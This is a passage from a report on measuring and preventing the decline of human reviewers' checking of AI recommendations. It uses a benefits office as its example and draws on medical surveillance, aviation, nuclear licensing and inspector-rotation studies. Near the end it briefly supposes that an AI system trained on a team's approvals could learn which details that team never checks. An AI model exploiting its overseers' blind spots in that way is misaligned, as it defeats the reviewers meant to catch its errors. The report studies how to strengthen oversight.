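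Medical charts adjust for how sick each patient was, and the office can adjust for how hard each planted error is to find. In the basic chart, the odds of a miss are 3.5 times as high at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one. If careful caseworkers miss one kind of error 10% of the time, applying the same multiple to those odds gives a weight of 1.03 for missing it and −0.22 for catching it. For an error they miss half the time, the weights are 0.44 and −0.81. Missing the easier error counts more than twice as much as missing the harder one, so a month of difficult tests doesn't show up as drift.

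Each caseworker sees so few planted cases that an individual chart would take more than six months on average to signal even a full drop. The pooled chart is therefore the better alarm, though it may miss one person's decline if everyone else is doing well.

### Onset, alarm and delivery

When the chart raises an alarm, an investigator will want to know when the decline began. The simplest estimate is the last time the score was at zero before it climbed to the alarm level. Assareh and Mengersen point out that this estimate comes with no measure of its uncertainty. Their statistical model gives a range of likely dates and was more accurate in simulations based on heart surgery records. The model assumes a sudden change, so it suits a cut in the time allowed for each claim better than a habit that forms slowly. Any single onset date for such a habit is partly an artifact of the method.

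The estimated onset is also much earlier than the date on which anyone could have known about it. Suppose, as before, that the head of claims cuts the time target on March 4. The score leaves zero on March 9 and reaches 4 on March 30, but the quality officer updates the chart only once a quarter. The head of claims receives the result on May 3. Three dates then matter for attribution:

| Date | Event | Who has to explain what they did |
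|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Estimated onset | The person who changed the working conditions shortly before |
| March 30 | First possible alarm | From now on, whoever decides how often to update the chart and report it |
| May 3 | Delivery to a named person | From now on, the head of claims |

In April, the head of claims had received none of the five weeks of warnings, so could not fairly be accused of ignoring them. Someone was still responsible for the delay, because someone chose a quarterly schedule. The log should therefore record what the chart showed, when the result reached a named person, and when that person opened it.

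English hospitals already work with gaps of this kind. Since 2007, a unit at Imperial College London has run cumulative-sum charts on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every general hospital trust in England (a trust runs one or more hospitals). *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) gives the median timetable. A letter reaches the hospital and the national regulator three months after deaths cross the threshold. The regulator opens a case at six months and finishes at nine, though some cases take 14.

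The unit set the threshold high to protect confidence in the system, giving each chart a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. But 135 trusts with 122 charts each would still produce about 17 false alarms a year. False alarms could therefore account for up to 49 (19%) of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013. They would also add up in an organization that charts dozens of teams and error types.

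In the year before an alert, the risk of death relative to what the patients' condition predicted rose by about 5% a month. It fell by 61% over the nine months afterward and reached the expected level within 18 months. The letters can't explain all of the fall, because they took three months to arrive and Cecil and colleagues found a 38% fall even when they allowed no time for the hospital to respond. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. Some of the fall must also be regression to the mean, because an alert marks an unusually bad period and more ordinary months tend to follow. The study is decent evidence that such charts can run on a national scale, but it does not establish that alerts save lives. The benefits office should be similarly cautious about crediting an alarm if its catch rate recovers afterward.

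### Bristol and Shipman

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a close relative of the cumulative-sum chart to two British medical scandals to see when it would have signalled a problem. The scandals were children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many babies died, and the murders of patients by Harold Shipman, a family doctor, over more than two decades.

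For Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published. A public inquiry that ended in 2001 found that between 30 and 35 more children under one had died there from 1991 to 1995 than in a typical English unit. How many of those deaths an alarm would have prevented depends on how the hospital would have responded, and its history with the data it already had is not encouraging. According to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report*, Bristol was "awash with data". The surgeons and their colleagues kept computerized records, held audit meetings, sent annual returns to the national register and received the national figures back.

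No one had the job of acting on the figures. A government advisory group on specialist services thought the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were monitoring quality, while the college thought the advisory group or the hospital was doing it. By early 1993, Stephen Bolsin, an anesthetist at the hospital, had figures suggesting that two operations had higher death rates in Bristol than elsewhere, according to the BRI Inquiry's *Final Report Annex A*. His numbers were small, but they were a specific warning. The inquiry concluded that it took years for anyone to take people's concerns seriously.

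Bristol also shows the danger of comparing an organization only with its own past. Death rates were falling at other centers but not there, and the inquiry described a failure to progress more than a deterioration. A frozen baseline of Bristol's own results might never have raised an alarm. The problem became visible through the national register, which provided an outside standard.

For Shipman, the test could have signalled in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors he was compared with. Police arrested him in 1998. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones, most of whom died after 1985, so the choice of comparison would have mattered a great deal. Spiegelhalter and Best stress that the earlier date is only theoretical, because figures on deaths among each family doctor's patients had never been available. Unlike at Bristol, no one could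 have calculated the score.

In both analyses, the researchers already knew where to look. A fairer test is to count how many innocent people a chart would flag. Spiegelhalter and Best describe a pilot that applied cumulative-sum charts to 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the threshold, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained the deaths. *Following Shipman*, the 2003 report on the pilot, puts the number flagged at 33 instead of 12, presumably because the researchers set the charts differently.

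Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts for screening, with a cautious investigation in several stages after each signal. At the benefits office, the quality officer might first look for recording mistakes, then check whether the planted cases had become harder or the AI system had changed, and only then ask what the caseworkers were doing differently. The officer should record who closed the alarm and why, and who reset the score to zero. Otherwise, a manager could hide a decline by resetting the score whenever it climbed.

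### Watching ordinary work

An alarm on planted cases does not explain why caseworkers are missing errors. To find out, someone has to watch them work. Airlines have a well-developed method for this, the Line Operations Safety Audit, which researchers at the University of Texas developed with several carriers in the 1990s. It examines routine flights, unlike a proficiency check, in which pilots know that an examiner is grading them and fly accordingly. An audit goes roughly as follows:

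1. Management and the pilots' union agree that the airline will not punish anyone for what the observers see.
2. The airline chooses observers whom pilots trust, trains them, and checks that they record the same events in the same way.
3. An observer asks the crew for permission and rides in the cockpit's spare seat on an ordinary flight.
4. The observer writes down the hazards the crew faced, the errors they made, whether anyone caught each error, and what happened next. The notes contain no names.
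5. Analysts and representatives of the airline's pilots go through the notes together and remove anything that was not an error under the airline's own procedures.
6. The airline picks a few common problems to work on, tells the pilots what it found, and repeats the audit some years later to see whether those problems have decreased.

The fifth step is particularly useful for detecting drift because it requires the airline to compare practice with written procedure item by item. If most crews skip the same checklist item, they may have become careless, or the item may be useless. Once the airline notices the departure, it can decide whether to retrain the crews or remove the item.

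In the benefits office, an observer could spend a morning beside each caseworker who volunteers. The observer might find that the income records take 90 seconds to load, or that caseworkers open them on a second screen while answering the phone. The log would show only that the records were open. Repeating the observations a year later would show whether habits had changed since the baseline.

People are more careful when someone is sitting next to them. The promise not to punish anyone reduces this problem but cannot remove it, and volunteers may be more careful than those who decline. Observers therefore probably underestimate how often people skip checks. If the bias stays about the same from year to year, the trend is still informative. Because the notes leave out names, they cannot show which caseworker skipped the records. They can still help attribute responsibility to managers if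 the office records which manager received the findings and when.

### Rereading accepted cases

The second kind of periodic audit tests results. An experienced caseworker takes a random sample of AI recommendations that colleagues accepted and decides each claim again from the original documents. This second reader should see neither the AI system's recommendation nor the first caseworker's decision, because either could bias their judgment. If the two caseworkers disagree, a third person settles the case.

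This gives a catch rate for real errors, which planted cases cannot supply. The office also has to recheck its overrides, to separate the ones that corrected a mistake from the ones that introduced one. Then:

catch rate = correct overrides ÷ (correct overrides + errors among accepted cases)

In the earlier example, caseworkers rightly overrode 70 recommendations in a month and accepted 921. Suppose a second reader checks 200 of the accepted claims and finds seven errors, or 3.5%. At that rate, about 32 errors got through in all 921, so the caseworkers caught 70 of about 102 errors, a catch rate of 69%. If reviewing later deteriorates so that only 15 overrides are correct, and the second reader finds 17 errors in 200 of the 976 accepted claims, then about 83 errors have got through and the catch rate has fallen to 15%.

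Seven errors in 200 are consistent with a true error rate of about 1.7% to 7%, so the first catch rate could be anywhere from 52% to 82%. The second could be anywhere from about 10% to 22%. A sample of this size can therefore show a collapse in the catch rate but not a modest decline. Reviewing it at ten minutes a claim takes an experienced person more than 33 hours, so a small office might run the audit every quarter and use planted cases in between.

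Rereading can catch a lapse of attention, but it doesn't help when every reader lacks the same knowledge. Manheim and Homewood observe that auditing past decisions is useful only if the auditor can recognize what went wrong. If nobody in the office understands how the AI system treats irregular earnings, a second reader will approve the same bad refusals as the first, and the office will record an excellent catch rate. The office can partly guard against this by including cases that a tribunal has already decided, without telling the second reader which they are.

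A good catch rate also doesn't account for recommendations that bypass the caseworkers. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation when an organization has no better measure. If 95% of recommendations reach a caseworker, caseworkers catch 70% of the errors in them, and the office corrects 90% of those errors before anyone loses money, oversight prevents about 60% of the harm it could have prevented. A standing permission that exempts simple claims from review would lower coverage without changing the catch rate.

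### Independent auditors and empty audits

The person who signed the baseline has a reason to want the audit to find no change. If the head of claims chooses the sample, edits the report or decides whether the auditor gets another contract, the findings will tend to be reassuring. The auditor should choose the cases, have direct access to the records and report to someone above the manager whose decisions are being audited. Bristol had nothing like this, because the doctors alone judged whether their work was good enough.

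A formally independent body can also lose its independence while the organization chart stays the same. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes concerns about the US government's center for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department. The government recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Such a request does not appear in the chart, so auditors should log changes in whom they report to, as they would log a change in a caseworker's quota.

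In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as audits spread through British public life, they increasingly examined an organization's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Organizations responded by producing the documents that auditors wanted to see. An audit could then reassure everyone while having little connection to daily practice, or it could do harm by leading people to reorganize their work around what was easy to document.

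The objection applies to human oversight. In the twelfth month, when most caseworkers were clicking "confirm" without reading, an auditor could still have visited the benefits office, found a signed policy, full training records and a caseworker's name on every decision, and reported that oversight was in place. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that without documentation that outsiders can review, AI companies' claims of oversight are indistinguishable from "performative safety-washing". Whether their remedy works depends on what the documentation contains, because more policies and sign-off sheets would repeat the problem Power describes.

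Outcome sampling addresses the first part of Power's criticism well. An auditor who reopens 200 accepted claims examines the work itself, so caseworkers cannot satisfy that auditor by filling in a form. Planted cases have the same advantage. But an organization gains nothing from being able to sample if it doesn't do so. Uber could review recordings of its self-driving test operators but rarely did so before a fatal crash in 2018.

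The reply is weaker where the right answer is a matter of judgment. Two careful people can agree that a claimant earned $900 in March but disagree about whether a proposed code change is good enough or whether a family has exceptional needs. A second reader's disagreement there does not prove an error, and an office that counted it as one would push caseworkers toward whatever the auditors preferred. Sampling also does not make managers act on the results. Staff at Bristol discussed actual deaths at their audit meetings, and the unit still carried on. An audit report therefore needs a named recipient and a deadline for a written response, even if the response is that nothing will change.

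### The outside auditors of six AI companies

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors, adding deadlines to the voluntary AI accord they had signed in September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments remain voluntary, and the agreement sets no deadline for completing the audits.

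The published terms concern the behavior of AI models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying the auditor will "monitor model safety". The planned controls would monitor the models' alignment in critical areas and keep them from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. The quoted wording does not mention the people who approve a model's actions or read its monitoring alerts, so a company could apparently comply without measuring how many problems those people catch.

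An auditor could still interpret the task more broadly. If a company's case for a model's safety relies on employees reviewing what the model does, an auditor who never tests those employees has checked only part of the case. The auditor could ask for the combined miss rate that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes and compare it with a fixed baseline at the next audit.

The companies also said they would aim to have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance. If the committee receives a baseline catch rate at that meeting, the minutes will record who knew the figure and when. If it is told only that an auditor has been hired, the company will have the kind of audit that Power described.

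## Recertifying reviewers and reauthorizing the system

If an audit finds that checking has declined, nobody is required to act on it. The caseworkers keep their authority to review, and the office keeps running the AI system, until somebody decides otherwise. Requiring renewal puts an end date on both, so somebody has to act for either to continue.

Recertification is a periodic test that a caseworker must pass to keep the authority to review. The deployment needs periodic reauthorization, which means someone must sign a decision that the AI system may keep running with its present oversight, or the permission lapses. The benefits office needs both. All ten caseworkers could pass a test in January and still be unable to check the system properly in June, because the vendor has released a new version or the head of claims has cut the time per claim. Reauthorizing the system, in turn, does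 not test whether caseworker 17 can still calculate an entitlement.

### Nuclear operators and airline pilots

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who work a reactor's controls. Under *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, each license covers one plant and lasts six years. During that time, operators requalify in cycles of at most 24 months, each with a comprehensive written exam and annual operating tests.

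The standard program lists 27 maneuvers and malfunctions, including a reactor startup, a cooling leak and the failure of an automatic control system. Operators practice 12 of them every year and the others every two years, and they can use a simulator for those they do not perform at the plant. With the NRC's approval, a plant can instead use a program based on an analysis of the job. Many of these events are so rare that an operator could work for decades without encountering one, so ordinary shifts would not maintain the skills to handle them.

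If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training, and proof that it was completed, before the operator returns to licensed duties. The plant must keep the exam papers, the operator's answers and the records of any retraining until the license is renewed. An investigator could therefore find out which procedure an operator got wrong and what the plant did about it.

An operator must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working alone again. When a license is due for renewal, the NRC considers test results and past performance, including any violations or reprimands.

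Plants normally test their own staff, which is the weak point because a plant short of licensed operators has a reason to make its tests easy. Operators once had to pass an exam run by the NRC during each six-year license. The NRC proposed dropping this requirement in 1993, and the final rule appeared in the Federal Register (1994). The NRC can still check a plant's tests by asking for copies, or give its own.

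Airline captains face more frequent checks. Under the federal rule in LegalFix's *§ 121.441 Proficiency checks*, a captain must have passed a proficiency check in the same type of aircraft within the past 12 months. The captain must also have completed either a check or an approved simulator course within the past six months. The rule forbids an overdue pilot to serve and the airline to use one, so both are responsible for tracking the date. A separate rule, eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, requires flying experience within the past 90 days.

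American airline rules also treat a cluster of failures as evidence about the training. According to the eCFR, trainees who progress quickly can skip some of their flight hours if they pass the flight check. If trainees at one training base fail 20% of these checks within six months, the airline can no longer reduce hours there until the regulator finds that the training has improved. Similarly, if three of a benefits office's ten caseworkers failed, the office could examine its training and workload before sending those three on a course.

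Similar rules for caseworkers might require an annual test, a minimum number of claims decided each quarter without the AI system, and supervised work after a long absence. The EU's AI Act will require overseers to be competent, but it does not prescribe such a test.

### Whether unaided skill fades

Recertification makes most sense if people lose the ability to do a task once a machine does it for them. The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. The system was on for some days and off for others. The study compared the colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in roughly the three months before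 and after its introduction.

Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The decline of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was no higher than before the clinics had the system.

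Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, and the clinics took patients from their waiting lists instead. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The study has no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important omission and adds that the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about equally often in both periods.

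Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, which sounds more like a change of habit. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practice that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They think this is harmless unless the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate performance figures with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they called for rigorous trials.

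A Norwegian trial has since tested the idea with a different design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

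| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed. For experienced doctors, the results are precise enough to make a lasting decline as large as the Polish one unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once people stop using the system. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, so their skills had no reason to decline. They gained nothing from it even while it was on, perhaps because some of them disliked it and paid it little attention.

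A three-year Japanese study also found that detection without AI held up. However, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors found invasive cancers more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the system may distract them with trivial growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. It would be too early to tell any organization that three months with an AI system makes its experts worse.

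Evidence from aviation is more specific about which skills are at risk. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their ability to remember procedures, keep track of position and do mental calculations had deteriorated significantly.

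*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) turned off. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact anyway. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which none of them had practiced recently. They missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on these cognitive tasks.

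Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that any individual's skills had declined. Still, their results fit the earlier experiment. This is a concern for the benefits office because a caseworker's job consists almost entirely of remembering rules, calculating and noticing when something is odd, and these skills seem to fade without practice. A recertification test should therefore include claims that the caseworker decides from the original documents, without an AI recommendation.

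### Whether recertification improves the work

Tests can show that someone has a skill, but people usually hope that testing will also improve the work. American internists, doctors who treat adults, provide a natural experiment. Those who earned certification from the American Board of Internal Medicine before 1990 keep it for life, while those who earned it later had to renew it every ten years, partly by passing an exam.

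In 2014, Bradley Gray and colleagues compared the Medicare patients of internists certified in 1989, whose certificates did not expire, with those of internists certified in 1991, who had to renew theirs. The renewal requirement made no detectable difference to the growth in hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent, but costs grew slightly less for patients whose internists had to renew. The same year, John Hayes and colleagues compared 105 internists in the Veterans Affairs health system and found no significant difference between those who had to renew and those who did not on any of ten measures of care.

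A 2018 study by Gray and colleagues was more favorable. Internists who had renewed their certification did somewhat better on most measures, such as regular testing of patients with diabetes, than those who had let it lapse. But conscientious doctors are probably more likely to renew, so renewal may not have caused the better care. Gray also worked for the board that runs the exam. The 2014 comparisons are more convincing because the doctors did not choose which rule applied to them.

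The exam might still keep a few dangerously out-of-date doctors from practicing, even if the averages don't change. But these results suggest that the benefits office should not expect a yearly test to make its caseworkers check more carefully in their daily work.

### What people can do and what they usually do

In 1988, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues distinguished maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance, what they do day to day. They asked supermarket cashiers to ring up a standard cart of groceries as quickly and accurately as possible, then compared the results with register data from their normal shifts. The two measures of speed correlated only weakly, at roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so a manager who chose the fastest cashiers by the test would often have picked people who were unremarkable at work.

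A test measures maximum performance when people know someone is evaluating them, accept that they should try hard, and have to sustain the effort for only a short time. A recertification exam meets all three conditions, which are absent when a caseworker reads the thirtieth claim of the afternoon. Drift is a decline in usual performance, so a caseworker could drift for a year and still pass every exam.

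The World Economic Forum opinion piece on the oversight paradox calls for rules that require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the AI system. That would be better than requiring only that a reviewer be present, but it would test maximum performance, meaning what reviewers can do when they know they are being tested. If the doctors in the Polish clinics had become less attentive but kept their skill, an announced test would probably have found nothing wrong.

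The test is more useful when combined with planted cases in everyday work. Suppose the caseworkers catch 90% of the errors on the test but only 30% of similar ones hidden in their queues. They know how to find the errors, so retraining would waste money. The office should look at the quota, the length of sessions and the screen layout instead. If they catch 30% in both settings, they have probably lost the skill, and a longer time limit alone won't bring it back. The comparison works better for the whole team than for individuals, because each caseworker sees few planted cases. A test can present 20 errors in one morning, but it is less realistic.

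Near-universal pass rates are hard to interpret for much the same reason as low override rates. They could mean that everyone is competent, that the test is too easy, or that people can retake it until they pass. Suppose the office's test contains 20 wrong recommendations, and a caseworker has to catch at least 12 of them:

| Catch rate on the test | Chance of passing on one attempt | Chance of passing within three attempts |
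|---|---|---|
| 70% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25% | 58% |
| 40% | 6% | 16% |

These figures assume that nobody improves between attempts. With two retakes allowed, more than half of the caseworkers who miss half the errors would keep their authority by luck. The office should therefore record the score on every attempt and require retraining before a retake. A team whose average first score falls from 18 to 14 has declined noticeably, even if everyone still passes.

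Caseworkers may also learn only the kinds of error the test usually contains, as they could with planted cases. The nuclear rules limit this by having each exam sample from a long list of subjects, so operators cannot predict which will appear. The benefits office could vary its questions in the same way. It could also keep a few questions secret and unchanged from year to year to check whether the rest have become easier.

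### A permission that expires

If the office approves its AI system without an end date, the system runs until someone decides to stop it. A head of claims can keep it running for another year by doing nothing, without leaving a record that anyone chose to. If the approval instead expires on January 15, the software stops showing recommendations that morning, and caseworkers decide every claim from the documents. To keep the system running, someone with authority has to sign and date a renewal.

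The software has to end the permission if the office misses the renewal date. If the office only gets a reminder email, its permission has no end date in practice.

A major change in any of the conditions recorded in the signed baseline should also end the permission early. Nuclear operators' licenses work somewhat like this, since they expire when the operator leaves the plant or no longer needs a license, even if years remain.

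The nuclear rules also contain an exception that the office should copy only with care. An operator who applies for renewal at least 30 days before the license expires keeps the old license until the NRC decides, however long that takes. This is fair to the operator, who can't control how fast the regulator works. But in the benefits office, the head of claims could submit a form and leave it pending for a year, and the system would again keep running without anyone deciding that it should. A single extension of fixed length would allow for delays without creating that loophole.

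If caseworkers take much longer to decide claims when the system is stopped, people will wait for money they need for rent, and the head of claims will be under enormous pressure to renew the system's permission regardless of the evidence. The threat to let the permission lapse is believable only if caseworkers can still decide claims unaided, so the two renewals depend on each other. Running without AI for one day a month would keep up caseworkers' skill and show the office how long it could tolerate a stop.

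How often to renew depends on how fast checking can decline. In the earlier example, the catch rate falls from 70% by two percentage points a month, with 100 wrong recommendations each month. If the office notices and restores the rate only once a year, about 156 additional errors get through each year. If it does so every quarter, about 48 do. But a manager who must sign four times a year may read less carefully each time. An annual approval that expires early if a drift alarm sounds would probably work better than a quarterly one.

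### Approval in stages at OpenAI

Similarly, AI companies require new approval each time a model reaches more people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves between stages. During research, the company confines models to isolated environments. While staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behavior closely. After release, the company adds protections against misuse.

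This gives each expansion a date and a reason to gather evidence. Attribution also depends on who decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since updated, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If advisers and leaders both record their views, an investigator can later tell whether the leaders followed or overruled the advice. Separating these roles does not make the decision independent, because the leaders still work for a company that earns money from releases.

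A review between stages also happens only when a model moves to another stage. If employees use a model internally for a year, their checking can decline all year without triggering a review. Each stage's approval therefore needs an expiry date too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes something closer to this for training. It argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Requiring evidence to continue, as well as to begin, is the main idea behind an expiring approval.

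### Renewals signed without reading

The person who signs a renewal can drift just as caseworkers do. In the first year, a head of claims might read the whole file and ask questions. By the fourth, the renewal is one of 30 forms in a folder, last year's caused no problems, and signing takes 40 seconds. The organization still has a signature for every renewal, but the signatures no longer add any oversight.

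A short file with the right comparison makes this less likely. Audit results belong in it, next to the figures from the last renewal:

| | Last renewal | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted cases | 70% | 46% |
| Estimated errors let through each month | 30 | 54 |
| Time allowed per claim | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| System version | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Caseworkers who passed the test on the first attempt | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
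| Alarms closed without any change | 0 | 2 |

The first line shows a serious decline, and the third suggests a cause that the head of claims can address. A signatory who saw only the fifth line would conclude that nothing had changed. The file should also explain what would happen to claimants if the permission lapsed, because a signatory cannot weigh 54 errors a month without knowing how long claimants would wait under the alternative.

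The form should require the signatory to write something that depends on reading the file, such as the current catch rate and why it is acceptable. It should also let the signatory renew, renew with conditions, or stop, with no option preselected. For example, the head of claims might renew for three months on condition that the time allowed per claim returns to ten minutes. Someone more senior should decide if the head's own performance depends on clearing the backlog.

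An organization with many AI systems can also test its signatories. If it handles 60 renewals a year, it could occasionally submit a file with a plainly unacceptable catch rate, under the same safeguards as for planted claims, and see whether anyone objects. An office with a single system would learn little this way because it has only one renewal a year. It could instead have the signatory explain the decision aloud to the caseworkers' representative, who would know that the time allowed for each claim had fallen to four minutes.

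## Rotating reviewers

The head of claims can see from a renewal file that checking has declined, but the caseworkers who now check less still do the work, and most of them probably think their habits are normal. Rotation changes who does the checking. Within a shift, a caseworker might review AI recommendations for an hour and then answer phones to stay attentive. Over months, the office might move that caseworker to another post and bring in someone who has not picked up the team's habits.

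An organization may need both breaks and rotation, because a caseworker who thinks the income records are optional will still skip them after a break, and a newcomer will still tire by late afternoon.

### Time limits on airport screening

European airports have to rotate screeners within a shift. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch, then stop reviewing for at least 10 minutes. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended other parts of these rules but not this limit.

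The evidence for the number is weak. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) report in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that it does not come from research on X-ray images. An airport security expert told them it probably came from vigilance experiments, in which people watch for simple, rare signals and often start to miss more of them after about 15 minutes.

A four-month study at one airport used projected threats to measure detection in longer sessions. One group of 19 screeners worked for about 20 minutes at a time, while another 22 could continue for up to an hour but were told to stop if they lost concentration. Both groups detected about 86% of the threats. In the longer sessions, detection held steady at the average pace of 8.7 images a minute (CASRA, *Science & Security*, 2023) but declined over time at about 12 a minute. Screeners also worked slightly faster and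 sent fewer bags for a hand search as a session went on, perhaps to save effort.

An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarize, also found that detection declined only at a busy pace, from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. But "busy" meant more than 5.4 images a minute, a threshold below the average pace in the newer study, so a limit that suits one workplace may not suit another.

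The newer study is weak evidence about a full hour of screening, because the screeners who could work that long stopped after about 35 minutes on average. They also worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a laboratory study by three of the same researchers, found that performance did not drop over 60 minutes with or without breaks, although breaks reduced distress. CASRA suggests considering sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, with close monitoring.

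The benefits office would still need to measure how long a caseworker can read claims before missing more errors. It could compare catch rates on errors planted in the first and second halves of a session. At 30 planted cases a month, the office would have about 90 cases for each half after six months, enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points but not one of five.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that long periods of overseeing AI can become monotonous and detach experts from the core of their profession. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. An hour of deciding claims unaided would give a caseworker both practice and a rest from approving AI recommendations.

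### What newcomers notice

Studies of inspectors offer some of the best evidence on rotation over months and years. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined seven years of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants. Inspection results reliably predicted later product recalls, but less so as the same investigator kept returning. Regardless of what the inspection found, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

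INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) quotes Siemsen's suggestion that familiarity may let a plant relax its standards. The researchers estimated that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel.

The estimate makes the policy look well worth adopting, but it comes from past patterns, and nobody has tested the policy. If the FDA tended to send the same investigator back to troubled plants, those plants might have had more recalls under any investigator. The 57% figure also rests on few cases, since the appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* counts only 171 third visits among 4,767 inspections.

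In Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010, Jin and Lee found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning ones (*A Tale of Repetition*). They attribute the gap both to inspectors looking harder on a first visit and to restaurants learning what their regular inspector cares about and fixing those things. Something like the second effect could occur if a developer trained an AI system on one team's approvals, because the system might learn which details that team never checks.

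Rotation can also change behavior before anyone moves. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank that routinely reassigned its loan officers. Officers who expected to hand over a borrower reported more accurately and disclosed more bad news about repayment, because admitting a problem hurt their careers less than having a successor expose it. A caseworker who knows that someone else will take over the queue has a similar reason to mention what has gone unchecked.

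Evidence from financial auditing is more mixed. American rules require the partner leading a public company's audit to step down after five years. China also requires partners to rotate, and Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors there corrected clients' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. In the United States, Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found no change in how often companies misstated their accounts after a new partner arrived, although companies discovered and announced more past errors.

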